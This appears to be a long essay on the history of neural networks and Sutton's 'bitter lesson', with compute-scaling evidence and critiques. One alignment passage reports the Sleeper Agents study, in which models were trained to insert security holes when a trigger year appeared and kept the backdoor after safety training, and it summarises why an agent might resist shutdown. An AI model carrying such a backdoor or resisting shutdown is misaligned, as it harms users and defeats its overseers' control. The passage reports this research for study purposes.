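# Scale compute or protect heterodoxy: two lessons from deep learning's success and their use in AI alignment

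## How neural networks fell out of favour and came back

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from data. Most of what companies now sell as artificial intelligence (AI) runs on neural networks, usually with many layers of units, and training these many-layered networks is called deep learning. For long stretches since the 1950s, most AI researchers thought neural networks were unpromising. They were wrong, and people who think about how to organise research have drawn two lessons from their mistake. The scaling lesson is that research should favour general methods that improve with more computing power. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, gave this idea its best-known form in 2019 as "the bitter lesson". The heterodoxy lesson is that fields should protect unpopular lines of research, because a persistent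 minority turned out to be right about neural networks.

Both lessons draw on the history of neural networks, and the popular version of that history is misleading. Neural networks went through two low periods, with a boom between them that drew in thousands of people and tens of millions of dollars, and US government agencies paid for some of the decisive early work. *The AI superstars at Google, Facebook, Apple* (Onstad, 2018), a magazine profile of the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, says he spent thirty years on an idea that most scientists dismissed as nonsense, until he was proved right in 2012. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a scholarly account, similarly says that the rival camp in AI long "mocked and ostracized" the networks. These descriptions are fair only for particular years.

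### Units, weights and rules

Each unit in a network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on an output that depends on the sum. In a network that sorts photographs, the input layer takes in the pixel values. One or more hidden layers then process them, and the outputs of the last layer stand for the possible answers, such as "cat" or "lorry". CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* describes each hidden layer as adding a level of abstraction. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

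The usual training method, backpropagation, starts by running the network on an example whose right answer the developers know. A formula compares the network's output with that answer and yields a single number, the error *E*. The algorithm then works backwards from the output layer, applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer, and finds for every weight *w* how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. Finally it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

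Δ*w* = −η ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The whole cycle then repeats, often millions of times. The backward sweep makes the method practical because it gives all the slopes together and takes roughly as much calculation as one or two ordinary runs. Nudging each weight separately to see whether the error fell would require a fresh run of the network for every weight, and a network may have millions of weights. Even with the backward sweep, the arithmetic adds up. Researchers call the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system "compute".

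For most of the period, the main rival to neural networks was symbolic AI. Its researchers held that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols according to rules, so they wrote the rules down. Expert systems, the school's commercial product in the 1980s, stored specialists' knowledge as explicit instructions. Connectionism, the tradition that looks for intelligence in neural networks, produced systems made of weights rather than readable instructions.

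### The perceptron and its critics

In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the US Navy, held a press event in Washington to announce its support for the perceptron, a neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine one day to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In Rosenblatt's much humbler demonstration, an IBM computer simulated the perceptron, which learned to tell whether a square lay on the left or the right of its field of view and was right in 97 of 100 trials. It relied on which part of the field the square covered and could not have told a square from a triangle of about the same size, as Olazaran points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). This doctoral thesis draws on interviews with many of the participants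 and is the best guide to what followed the announcement. Rosenblatt's team then built a physical machine, the Mark I, which had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms*, a history of AI's lean years in Communications of the ACM.

Marvin Minsky, who had worked on neural networks before turning to symbolic AI, set out with Seymour Papert to establish what such a machine could never do. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* dealt mainly with networks that have a single layer of adjustable weights. The best-known limitation of these networks is that they cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit has inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, and fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*. For the unit to fire when only one input is on, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*. For it not to fire when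 both inputs are off, *t* cannot be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*, and hence greater than *t*, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the unit fire when both inputs are on. Adding a hidden layer solves the problem, but Rosenblatt's group had no reliable way to train one.

Olazaran shows that the field was in serious trouble by 1965 or 1966, before the publication of the book usually said to have killed it, though many of the book's arguments were already in circulation. Three American groups might have answered Minsky and Papert. Bernard Widrow, whose group had built its own networks, had moved on to antennas and telephone systems, where his learning algorithm was doing well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of money for neural networks in 1966 and switched to symbolic robotics. Rosenblatt, who led the third group, had lost the competition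 for funds. A former ONR official recalled that his office dealt in sums of forty or fifty thousand dollars, while the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions, and ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block published a reply in 1970, protesting that no enthusiast would regard the single-layer machine as a typical perceptron. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident the following year.

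The conclusion that neural networks were not worth pursuing thus never followed logically from the limits of a single layer, and this is the part of Olazaran's account most useful to a defender of minority views. Olazaran also follows a school of sociology that treats scientific disputes as contests for allies and resources. He argues that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of the dispute's ending and so cannot explain it. One can accept his history without accepting this argument, and his own interviews give a reason for caution. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through ONR and thought his critics unfair, said that a large perceptron would have been pointless at the time because the means of building it did not exist. If Yovits was right, a bigger grant in 1966 would have bought little, since the perceptron's backers lacked a training method and the hardware to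 run it on as well as money.

### The boom of the late 1980s

A few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, and some of those who revived them came from outside AI. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) and ONR funded the psychologists Jay McClelland and David Rumelhart, along with Hinton, to model human cognition. *From Brain to Machine* (2024), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, makes clear that the funders were not investing in a future industry. McClelland wanted to explain, for example, why people recognise a letter faster inside a word than in a random string, and says he was "never thinking about building an AI". In 1986 the group published two volumes of theory, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* showing that backpropagation could train hidden layers. McClelland concedes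 that others had worked out the method at around the same time, but credits his colleagues with the demonstrations that made people take notice.

Other things helped. Vardi, in *The Long Game of Research*, recalls that the physicist John Hopfield had made a mathematically clear case for useful networks in 1982, and that Japan's announcement of a large computing programme set off fears in America of falling behind. There were also striking early results. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to read English text aloud, learned from 1,024 words in about twelve hours of computer time. It pronounced its training text with 95 per cent accuracy and fresh text from the same speaker with 78 per cent. A commercial system built on hand-written rules, DECtalk, still did better, but admirers of NETtalk liked to say that DECtalk had taken fifteen years and NETtalk a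 summer. (DECtalk's designer retorted that the comparable part of his system had taken three.)

The growth that followed is hard to reconcile with accounts of continuous neglect. Olazaran reports that a 1985 meeting on neural networks had 60 participants and that its successor at Snowbird, Utah, in 1986 had 160. Widrow attended the Snowbird meeting after two decades away. Nobody recognised him, and he had to raise his hand when a speaker mentioned his 1963 work. In June 1987 about 1,500 people came to a conference in San Diego, and later that year about 750 attended the first Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) in Denver, which became one of machine learning's main conferences. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, two management researchers at MIT, counted authors in a database of 2,740 abstracts and estimated that the research community grew from 200 people to 1,200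 between 1986 and 1988.

Neural networks also attracted government funding. DARPA commissioned a study, directed by Widrow, that led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme, but the agency settled for $33 million over 28 months. Fields, a senior DARPA official, called the programme a gamble. He said it rested on the belief that large networks would perform well on large problems, although small networks performed modestly on small ones, and he admitted that no theory was good enough to support this belief. Advocates of scale would say something similar thirty years later. By 1989 NSF, ONR, NASA and the National Institutes of Health all had neural network programmes, and the European Community and several European governments had started their own.

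This boom coincided with the start of a slump in AI as a whole. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999, according to Communications of the ACM, which attributes the slump to the collapse of the market for expert systems. Attendance began to fall at general AI meetings, where the symbolic school was strongest, just as meetings on neural networks were running out of seats. The attendance figures fit poorly with Vardi's account, which traces the "AI winter" that lasted into the 1990s to disappointment with neural networks.

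### The second decline and the Canadian programme

Enthusiasm for neural networks faded from the mid-1990s, despite some success. At Bell Labs, a team that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had trained networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 NCR put the technology into machines that banks used to read cheques. The leading AI textbook, first published in 1995, gave neural networks one chapter out of 27. According to Communications of the ACM, they then remained marginal until the 2010s.

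By then, much of AI had itself turned to statistics and learning from data, so neural networks had to compete with other learning methods. A popular one was the support vector machine, which sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, whereas backpropagation may settle on a poor set of weights. It also came with mathematical guarantees and worked well on the small data sets then available. But people usually had to choose beforehand which features of the data it would use. In computer vision, researchers designed these features by hand, for instance by writing code that counts the edges running in each direction in each patch of an image. A deep network is supposed to learn its own features, but with the computers and data sets of the 1990s it seldom learned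 them well enough to justify the effort.

Vardi quotes the citation for the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which describes LeCun, Hinton and Bengio in the early 2000s as among "a small group who remained committed" to neural networks. Bengio has said in interviews that he had to press his graduate students to work on them, because the students feared it would hurt their job prospects. Hinton and LeCun have said that reviewers rejected papers largely for using the method. These are recollections, told long afterwards, by people whose approach later succeeded. A comparison of rejection rates for neural network papers and other papers would be better evidence. Being out of favour meant scarce students, hostile reviewers and small grants, but all three men held research posts throughout.

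One source of support was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded mostly with public money. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), CIFAR's own account, dates the connection to 1987, when Hinton moved to the University of Toronto and became a CIFAR fellow. Canada's research council for science and engineering also supported him there. He had left the United States partly in protest at the role of American computer scientists in the Reagan government's missile defence programme, so far-sighted funding was not the only reason Canada gained him. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to launch the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme. Hinton led it for ten years, and LeCun was an early member. In 2005 the programme began a summer school with 28 students.

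Press accounts put CIFAR's commitment at about $10 million over ten years, but CIFAR's own retrospectives give no figure, so the sum is best treated as approximate. Divided among the fifteen or so researchers who came to the Vancouver hotel where the group made its case for support, it comes to less than $70,000 each per year. It was still a substantial commitment for CIFAR. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records a single federal agreement for the whole institute between April 2007 and August 2011, worth $25 million, or a little under $6 million a year. Funding in this second low period was far below that of the preceding boom, when DARPA's 1989 programme ran at about $14 million a year, in dollars that bought more.

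The money mostly helped researchers meet and talk to each other. *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) quotes a 2014 interview in which Hinton called the programme "crucial" because it put good people where they could exchange ideas. Hinton was a grateful recipient of the funding, so he is not a neutral witness. Whether neural networks would have come back anyway, a few years later and from somewhere else, is a harder question that belongs with the heterodoxy lesson.

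### AlexNet and after

The revival began in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton took two graduate students to Microsoft for a summer project, and within months, according to Communications of the ACM, their network had matched a system that a large company had worked on for more than a decade. A result in 2012 converted the wider field. It came from a yearly contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The photographs were drawn from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images assembled by Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network later known as AlexNet.

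A program could make five guesses for each image, and the contest counted an error if none was right. AlexNet was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time and the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features, 26.2 per cent. AlexNet won by almost 11 points in a contest where a gain of a point or two was respectable. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that the network had 60 million parameters (the weights and similar numbers adjusted during training) and that they trained it on 1.2 million images. This took five to six days on two graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips made for video games that are also good at doing many simple calculations at once. The Mark I perceptron had 512 weights, so AlexNet was more than a hundred thousand times larger.

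Little in the 2012 network was new in principle. Backpropagation had been famous since 1986, and LeCun had used convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, to recognise digits at Bell Labs. In Stanford HAI's article, McClelland says that sufficiently deep networks had previously been very hard to train and that there had been too little data. The computers of 2012 were also many orders of magnitude more powerful than Rumelhart's. Vardi also credits better algorithms. This history supports both those who credit compute and those who credit the people who kept the method usable until there was enough compute.

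Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, and in 2024 Hinton and Hopfield received the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies machine learning with neural networks. That same year McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton received a Golden Goose Award, an American prize for basic research with unforeseen benefits, for work that NSF and ONR had funded. By 2026 the approach that CIFAR had backed with about a million dollars a year was the foundation of an industry whose largest firms invest hundreds of billions.

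### What AI alignment is

Success on this scale drew attention to an old peculiarity of neural networks. A programmer can look up the rule that produced an expert system's answer, but the weights of a trained network have no documented correspondence to particular pieces of knowledge, as Communications of the ACM says of data-driven systems generally. Developers choose the examples and the measure of error, and they get a system that does well by that measure but may not be the system they wanted. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

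Researchers approach alignment in two broad ways, and the two lessons from deep learning's history bear on the choice between them. Empirical alignment work trains, tests or inspects existing models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove this behaviour, and found that it persisted in the largest models.

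A theoretical agenda is a research programme that seeks definitions, theorems or concepts before, or apart from, experiments on current models. One such agenda concerns shutdown. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues asked what goal would make an agent let its operators shut it down without trying to provoke them into doing so. They stated the requirements formally and analysed several candidate goals without training any networks, but none of the candidates met all the requirements.

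## The scaling lesson: general methods that use more compute win

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing compute end up ahead of methods with human knowledge built in, "and by a large margin". Sutton is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, so he was recommending the kind of method he had spent his career on. The essay is about a thousand words long and contains no measurements. Its argument rests on a pattern that he finds in four areas of AI and an explanation of why researchers repeatedly fail to anticipate it.

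### The argument in four steps

Sutton says that researchers try to build their own knowledge of a task into their programs. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying, but in the longer run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even obstruct further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who instead scaled up search or learning. Search means trying out many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves, and comparing the results. Learning means adjusting a program based on data, as backpropagation does. Sutton thinks these are the two kinds of technique that seem to keep improving however much compute they get.

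He attributes this to the price of compute, which has fallen exponentially for decades. (The familiar version of this trend is Moore's law, on which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Researchers planning a three-year project take the available computers as given, and if compute were fixed, using human knowledge would be one of the few ways to do better. But far more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. So each project can make sense by itself while the field as a whole goes in the wrong direction.

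Sutton concedes that using knowledge and using compute "need not run counter to each other". He thinks they usually do, because time spent on one is time lost to the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. The first two reasons concern people rather than programs, and a large enough laboratory might overcome them. The bitter lesson is thus a generalisation about how research tends to go, so a single successful hybrid does not refute it, but its strength depends on the cases that support it.

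### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton attributes the win to massive search on special hardware, and recalls the dismay of the many researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess. The science writer Michael Nielsen, in his notes on Sutton's essay, points out that Deep Blue also had a good deal of that understanding. It examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. For example, it gave a rook stuck behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn about half the credit it gave a rook on an open file. The designers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov.

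Nielsen therefore counts Deep Blue as a hybrid. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a purer example, came two decades later. It started with only the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Nielsen admits he has no evidence, but guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If he is right, Sutton's lesson correctly describes the direction of progress in chess, but a chess programmer who had followed his advice in 1990 would have lost for a long time.

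Go took longer than chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that after one move by each player, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in more than 130,000. Early programmers used human knowledge of Go to avoid searching so many possibilities, and Sutton judges these efforts "irrelevant, or worse" once others had learned to search at scale. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, with what the paper roughly estimates was 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. The paper also attributes a jump in playing strength after 2006 to a new algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of examining them all. Chips had been getting cheaper all along, but Go programs could not make much use of them until someone invented a suitable way to search.

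Sutton's third case is a speech recognition contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from data. These statistical systems won, and deep networks began to displace them from 2009. Generality is therefore relative, since hidden Markov models were more general than the systems they beat but more specialised than deep networks.

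Computer vision researchers once looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features, and Sutton says that all this has been thrown away. In the lecture slides *Engineering AI vs. Science AI*, Efros (2023), a Berkeley vision researcher who saw the change firsthand, estimates that deep learning made 80 per cent of pre-2013 papers obsolete.

In all four cases, the general method won. Sutton does not look for general methods that failed despite using more and more compute, or for tasks on which human design continued to work better. Nielsen suggests some tasks of the second kind. Programmers still write operating systems and pocket calculator software by hand, and he says better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large integers. If someone objects that these are not AI problems, Nielsen replies that this comes close to defining AI as whatever hand-written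 programs do badly. Sutton's argument also does not help anyone choose between general methods. Support vector machines learned from data, as neural networks did, and a student in 1996 could not have used Sutton's four steps to decide which of them to study.

### Why the better method can look worse

A made-up example shows how the argument works. Let *C* be the amount of compute available, relative to today. A knowledge-based method scores 50 + log₂(*C*) on some test, so each doubling of compute adds one point. A general method scores 20 + 4·log₂(*C*), so it starts 30 points behind and gains four points with each doubling. They draw level when

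50 + log₂(*C*) = 20 + 4·log₂(*C*)

which gives log₂(*C*) = 10, or ten doublings, and *C* = 1,024.

| Compute relative to today | Knowledge-based method | General method | Years, if compute doubles every two years | Years, if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 52 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| 32 | 55 | 40 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| 32,768 | 65 | 80 | 30 | 7.5 |

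If compute doubles every two years, a doctoral student who picks the general method will have a system that scores 28 after four years, while a rival's scores 52. Reviewers who reject the student's papers for poor results will be right about the results. The rival's method will win every head-to-head comparison for two decades before the general method overtakes it. NETtalk, the more general method, trailed DECtalk in this way in the 1980s.

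The two-year doubling corresponds to Moore's law, and the six-month doubling is close to what AI developers have achieved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which means doubling about every six months. Much of the difference comes from developers buying more chips, and spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected the growth of training compute to slow by around 2029 for lack of investment or chip factories. Sutton based his lesson only on the falling price of compute. If growth slowed from the six-month doubling to the two-year doubling when the general method was halfway to the crossing, the second half would take ten years instead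 of two and a half.

The date of the crossing also depends heavily on the slopes. If the general method gained three points per doubling instead of four, it would need fifteen doublings. If it gained two, it would need thirty, a billionfold increase in compute that would take sixty years at the slower rate of one doubling every two years. A single test at today's level of compute can't show the slopes. To estimate them, researchers have to run each method at several scales, and even then the lines may not stay straight.

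Sutton's concession is consistent with this. A hybrid that scored 50 + 4·log₂(*C*) would lead from the start and stay ahead, and it is mathematically possible. The claim that knowledge-based methods plateau assumes that such hybrids are rare because building in knowledge usually makes scores rise more slowly with compute.

### Two stronger claims

People often confuse the bitter lesson with the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on varied enough data. Nielsen quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who described OpenAI as a company betting on this hypothesis and expecting income from the resulting powerful capabilities to pay for the next round of scaling. The scaling hypothesis predicts what one particular method will achieve, whereas the bitter lesson only compares two broad kinds of method.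 Someone could accept the lesson but reject the hypothesis because they think the learning method that will finally succeed hasn't been invented yet. Sutton himself later doubted that large language models were a good example of his lesson. Someone could also accept the hypothesis but think a hybrid method would reach general intelligence with fewer resources.

More compute improves a program's results only if the program can use it. An expert system with a fixed list of rules gives the same answers on a faster computer, only sooner. The slogan that only compute matters leaves this out. Sutton gave the slogan some support when he wrote that the only thing that matters in the long run is "the leveraging of computation". But he also says that progress in speech recognition came when compute became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", and finding that means takes research.

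### Convolution, the Transformer and AlphaFold

Much of the most successful work in deep learning combines human design with learning, so it tests how much design the lesson can tolerate.

A convolutional network has a piece of human knowledge built in, that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. If a layer has 10,000 hidden units, and each has a separate weight for each of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 image, the layer has 100 million weights to learn. A convolutional layer can instead slide one 5 by 5 pixel detector over the whole image, which takes only 25 weights and reduces the multiplications from 100 million to about 250,000. This rules out an enormous number of useless networks and hardly any useful ones. In terms of the example, convolution raised the starting score and did not noticeably flatten the slope. Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few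 notions still built into modern vision systems, but he does not explain why it survived when the others did not.

The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlies today's language models. Its main predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads a text in order and passes a running summary from each word to the next, so each step must wait for the previous one. A Transformer lets each word draw directly on the others, so a computer can process all the positions in a training text at the same time. Its clever design builds in very little about grammar or meaning, but it makes better use of compute for learning. Sutton asks researchers to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and the Transformer fits that description well. The Transformer also contradicts the slogan that only compute matters, since the same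 chips running LSTMs would have produced worse models.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, fits the lesson less well. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind as saying that machine learning advanced rapidly in protein folding and several areas of physics because it was combined with domain knowledge such as symmetries. Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building into their systems. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told Nielsen that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the network has to respect the relevant symmetries.

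One way to reconcile them is to ask how good the domain knowledge is. It is exactly true that a molecule keeps its shape when rotated, whereas Sutton's examples of failure relied on incomplete or wrong guesses about how people see, hear and play chess. Rezende similarly thought that the bitter lesson applies mainly where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. This restricts the lesson, but it still applies to most of what people do with language and vision, where domain knowledge is weak.

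### The replies of Brooks and Welling

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main charge was that deep learning still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed the convolutions, chose the network for each problem, arranged the training and labelled the images. He also thought that networks did worse because they lacked knowledge that people have. One vision system mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Brooks argued that teaching a network this with millions of labelled pictures is a longer way of building the knowledge in.

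Brooks's other complaints are about the resources deep learning requires. Children can learn from a handful of examples what networks learn from millions. Training had become too expensive for most universities. Moore's law was slowing down, and the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Special chips could reduce power consumption, but people would have to design them, and each design would tie the hardware to one kind of network. Brooks wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including human effort.

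Brooks is right about ingenuity, but his point weakens Sutton's argument less than he supposed. Sutton said that people should design ways of learning and leave the content to be learned, and someone who designs a network for images need not know what distinguishes a lorry from a bus. A commenter on Brooks's post rightly observed that the hard part is encoding knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones, and that it is far from obvious how to do this. Brooks's objection about labels is also weaker now, because language models do most of their learning by predicting the next word in text that nobody labelled for the purpose, though developers still put much work into choosing the text.

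Brooks was right that cost would limit who could take part. Jan van Gemert, who heads a vision laboratory in Delft, told IO Magazine that a single person at Meta or Google can use more GPUs than his whole department has, and that he has given up trying to compete. But a method can be too expensive for most groups and still work better than the alternatives. The slowing of Moore's law is a more direct challenge to Sutton's premise that compute keeps getting cheaper. Nielsen accepted that the slowdown would gradually weaken the lesson, but guessed that compute per dollar would still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. So far, increased spending has more than made up for the slowdown.

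Max Welling, of the University of Amsterdam, raised a different problem in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (April 2019). He had a stake in the question, since his research topics include convolutional networks designed around geometric symmetries, according to the machine learning podcast TWIML. Welling started from a standard trade-off in statistics. A flexible method with few assumptions needs many examples to find a good answer, while a method with strong assumptions needs fewer but goes wrong if the assumptions are false. Researchers can therefore leave their own knowledge out when data are plentiful, but have to build it in when data are scarce. Go suited general methods because a program can generate unlimited games by playing itself. A self-driving car has to cope with rare events on real roads, and no perfect simulator exists to supply them.

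Welling's reply is the better of the two, because Sutton's explanation covers only compute. Cheaper chips do not by themselves produce more scans of rare diseases or more recordings of a dying language. It is less clear how often data will be the bottleneck. Van Gemert is betting that knowledge of the physical world will let vision systems learn from much less data. Researchers at Brown University (2026) point to general methods that already work with little data: some systems that generate three-dimensional objects train on fewer than a million examples, and 150,000 scans are enough to train a general model for CT images. A German university laboratory argued in FAU's *Artificial Intelligence* that compute would run short instead, because it took data to be doubling every 12 months and GPU power only every 18. It thought specialised models might then return.

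### Measuring what compute contributed

Thompson and colleagues tried to quantify the role of compute in five fields. For each field, they collected records of performance and computing power and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation in performance that compute accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
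| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 for each range | error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In every field, steady progress took exponentially growing compute, as in the example of the crossing lines. But the percentages attributed to compute include some of the gains from programming skill, because both rose over the decades. Thompson and colleagues say that their figure for compute includes the changes in algorithms needed to harness it. This can hide large gains from better software. In chess, for example, they cite a finding that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have reached Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. The protein result rests on only five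 systems. Two are versions of AlphaFold, and Thompson and colleagues had to estimate the first version's compute from that of another program.

Weather forecasting programs solve equations that physicists wrote down, on a grid that becomes finer as computers improve, and seismic models for oil exploration work in a similar way. These programs are full of human knowledge, and they have improved with compute for decades. The study is therefore good evidence that compute matters, but it is not evidence for the bitter lesson's further claim that methods without built-in knowledge make better use of compute.

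*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard historical estimate for language models. Ho and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of about 22,000. The compute used for training grew about ten-millionfold over the same period, so it supplied roughly three-fifths of the combined increase, counted in orders of magnitude. The Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or a fifth of the algorithmic gains on the same logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warned that this estimate might be too low if the Transformer had also made it easier to use more compute.

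Gundlach and colleagues tested that possibility by removing later refinements from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most refinements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. In these small experiments, all the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, far less than 22,000. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

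They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. After 2022, developers also adopted a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which contributes a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together the two changes account for 88 per cent of the estimated 3,360-fold total gain, again on a logarithmic scale, and the rest comes from refinements that help equally at every scale.

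In the terms of the example, most refinements raised the score by a fixed amount, while the Transformer changed the slope. This supports Sutton's lesson, since the invention that mattered most was the one that made the best use of growing compute. It also suggests that invention matters. Compute budgets were growing 4.1-fold a year, so a laboratory that had stayed with LSTMs would have been a factor of 352, or about four years, behind in 2023. But that estimate extrapolates a long way from the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about half as many as AlexNet. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that the exact figures are sensitive to the LSTM's slope, which more careful tuning might have improved.

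Better data may account for more of the progress than any of these estimates suggest. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated improvements in models between 2019 and 2025 from improvements in training text. The older text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer text came from the whole web, filtered by programs that predict which pages will help a model learn. The simple reading of their result is that most progress in that period came from better data, though they caution against reading it that way. The research institute Epoch AI, in *the least understood driver of ai progress*, likewise thinks that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for much of what people have measured. These findings may partly support Brooks, who said that human effort would move to choosing data, among other tasks.

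*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) examined about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models read the titles and abstracts and scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five aspects of Sutton's lesson, such as whether the method learns from data and whether it improves with compute. Scores on those two aspects rose, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, while scores on another aspect, search, did not. Papers with higher total scores tended to be cited more, but the link was weak. Total scores accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in citations among papers from 2015, 13 per cent in 2016 and 2017, and almost none in 2021.

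No human expert checked the scores, and the instructions to the language models named deep learning as an example of what should score highly, so the study largely tracks the spread of deep learning through the field. Citations measure what other researchers found useful or fashionable, so the peak around 2016 may mean only that deep learning papers drew the most attention while the method was still new.

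### From shares of progress to choices of research

The gains from compute and from new algorithms depend on each other, so these figures don't justify putting three-fifths of the effort into compute just because it is credited with three-fifths of the progress. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to an estimated 352-fold as compute budgets rose. That growth required both the invention and the larger budgets, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Estimates of progress also depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, and nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers.

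A share of past progress also doesn't measure how much one more researcher would contribute. Compute grew because chip makers improved their products and companies spent heavily, and a doctoral student can't influence either. The student can choose a method, but the data mostly cover methods that worked well enough to be published and adopted. The data include few general methods that used a lot of compute without success, so nobody can use them to calculate how often working on a general method succeeds.

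The measurements do support comparing methods at several scales before choosing between them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might do worse than its rival in small experiments but better in large ones, and that researchers with little compute couldn't discover this. In the late 1990s, for example, nobody could have trained a network the size of AlexNet on a million photographs, so those who kept working on neural networks couldn't run the test that would have shown whether they were right.

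## The heterodoxy lesson: a persistent minority was right

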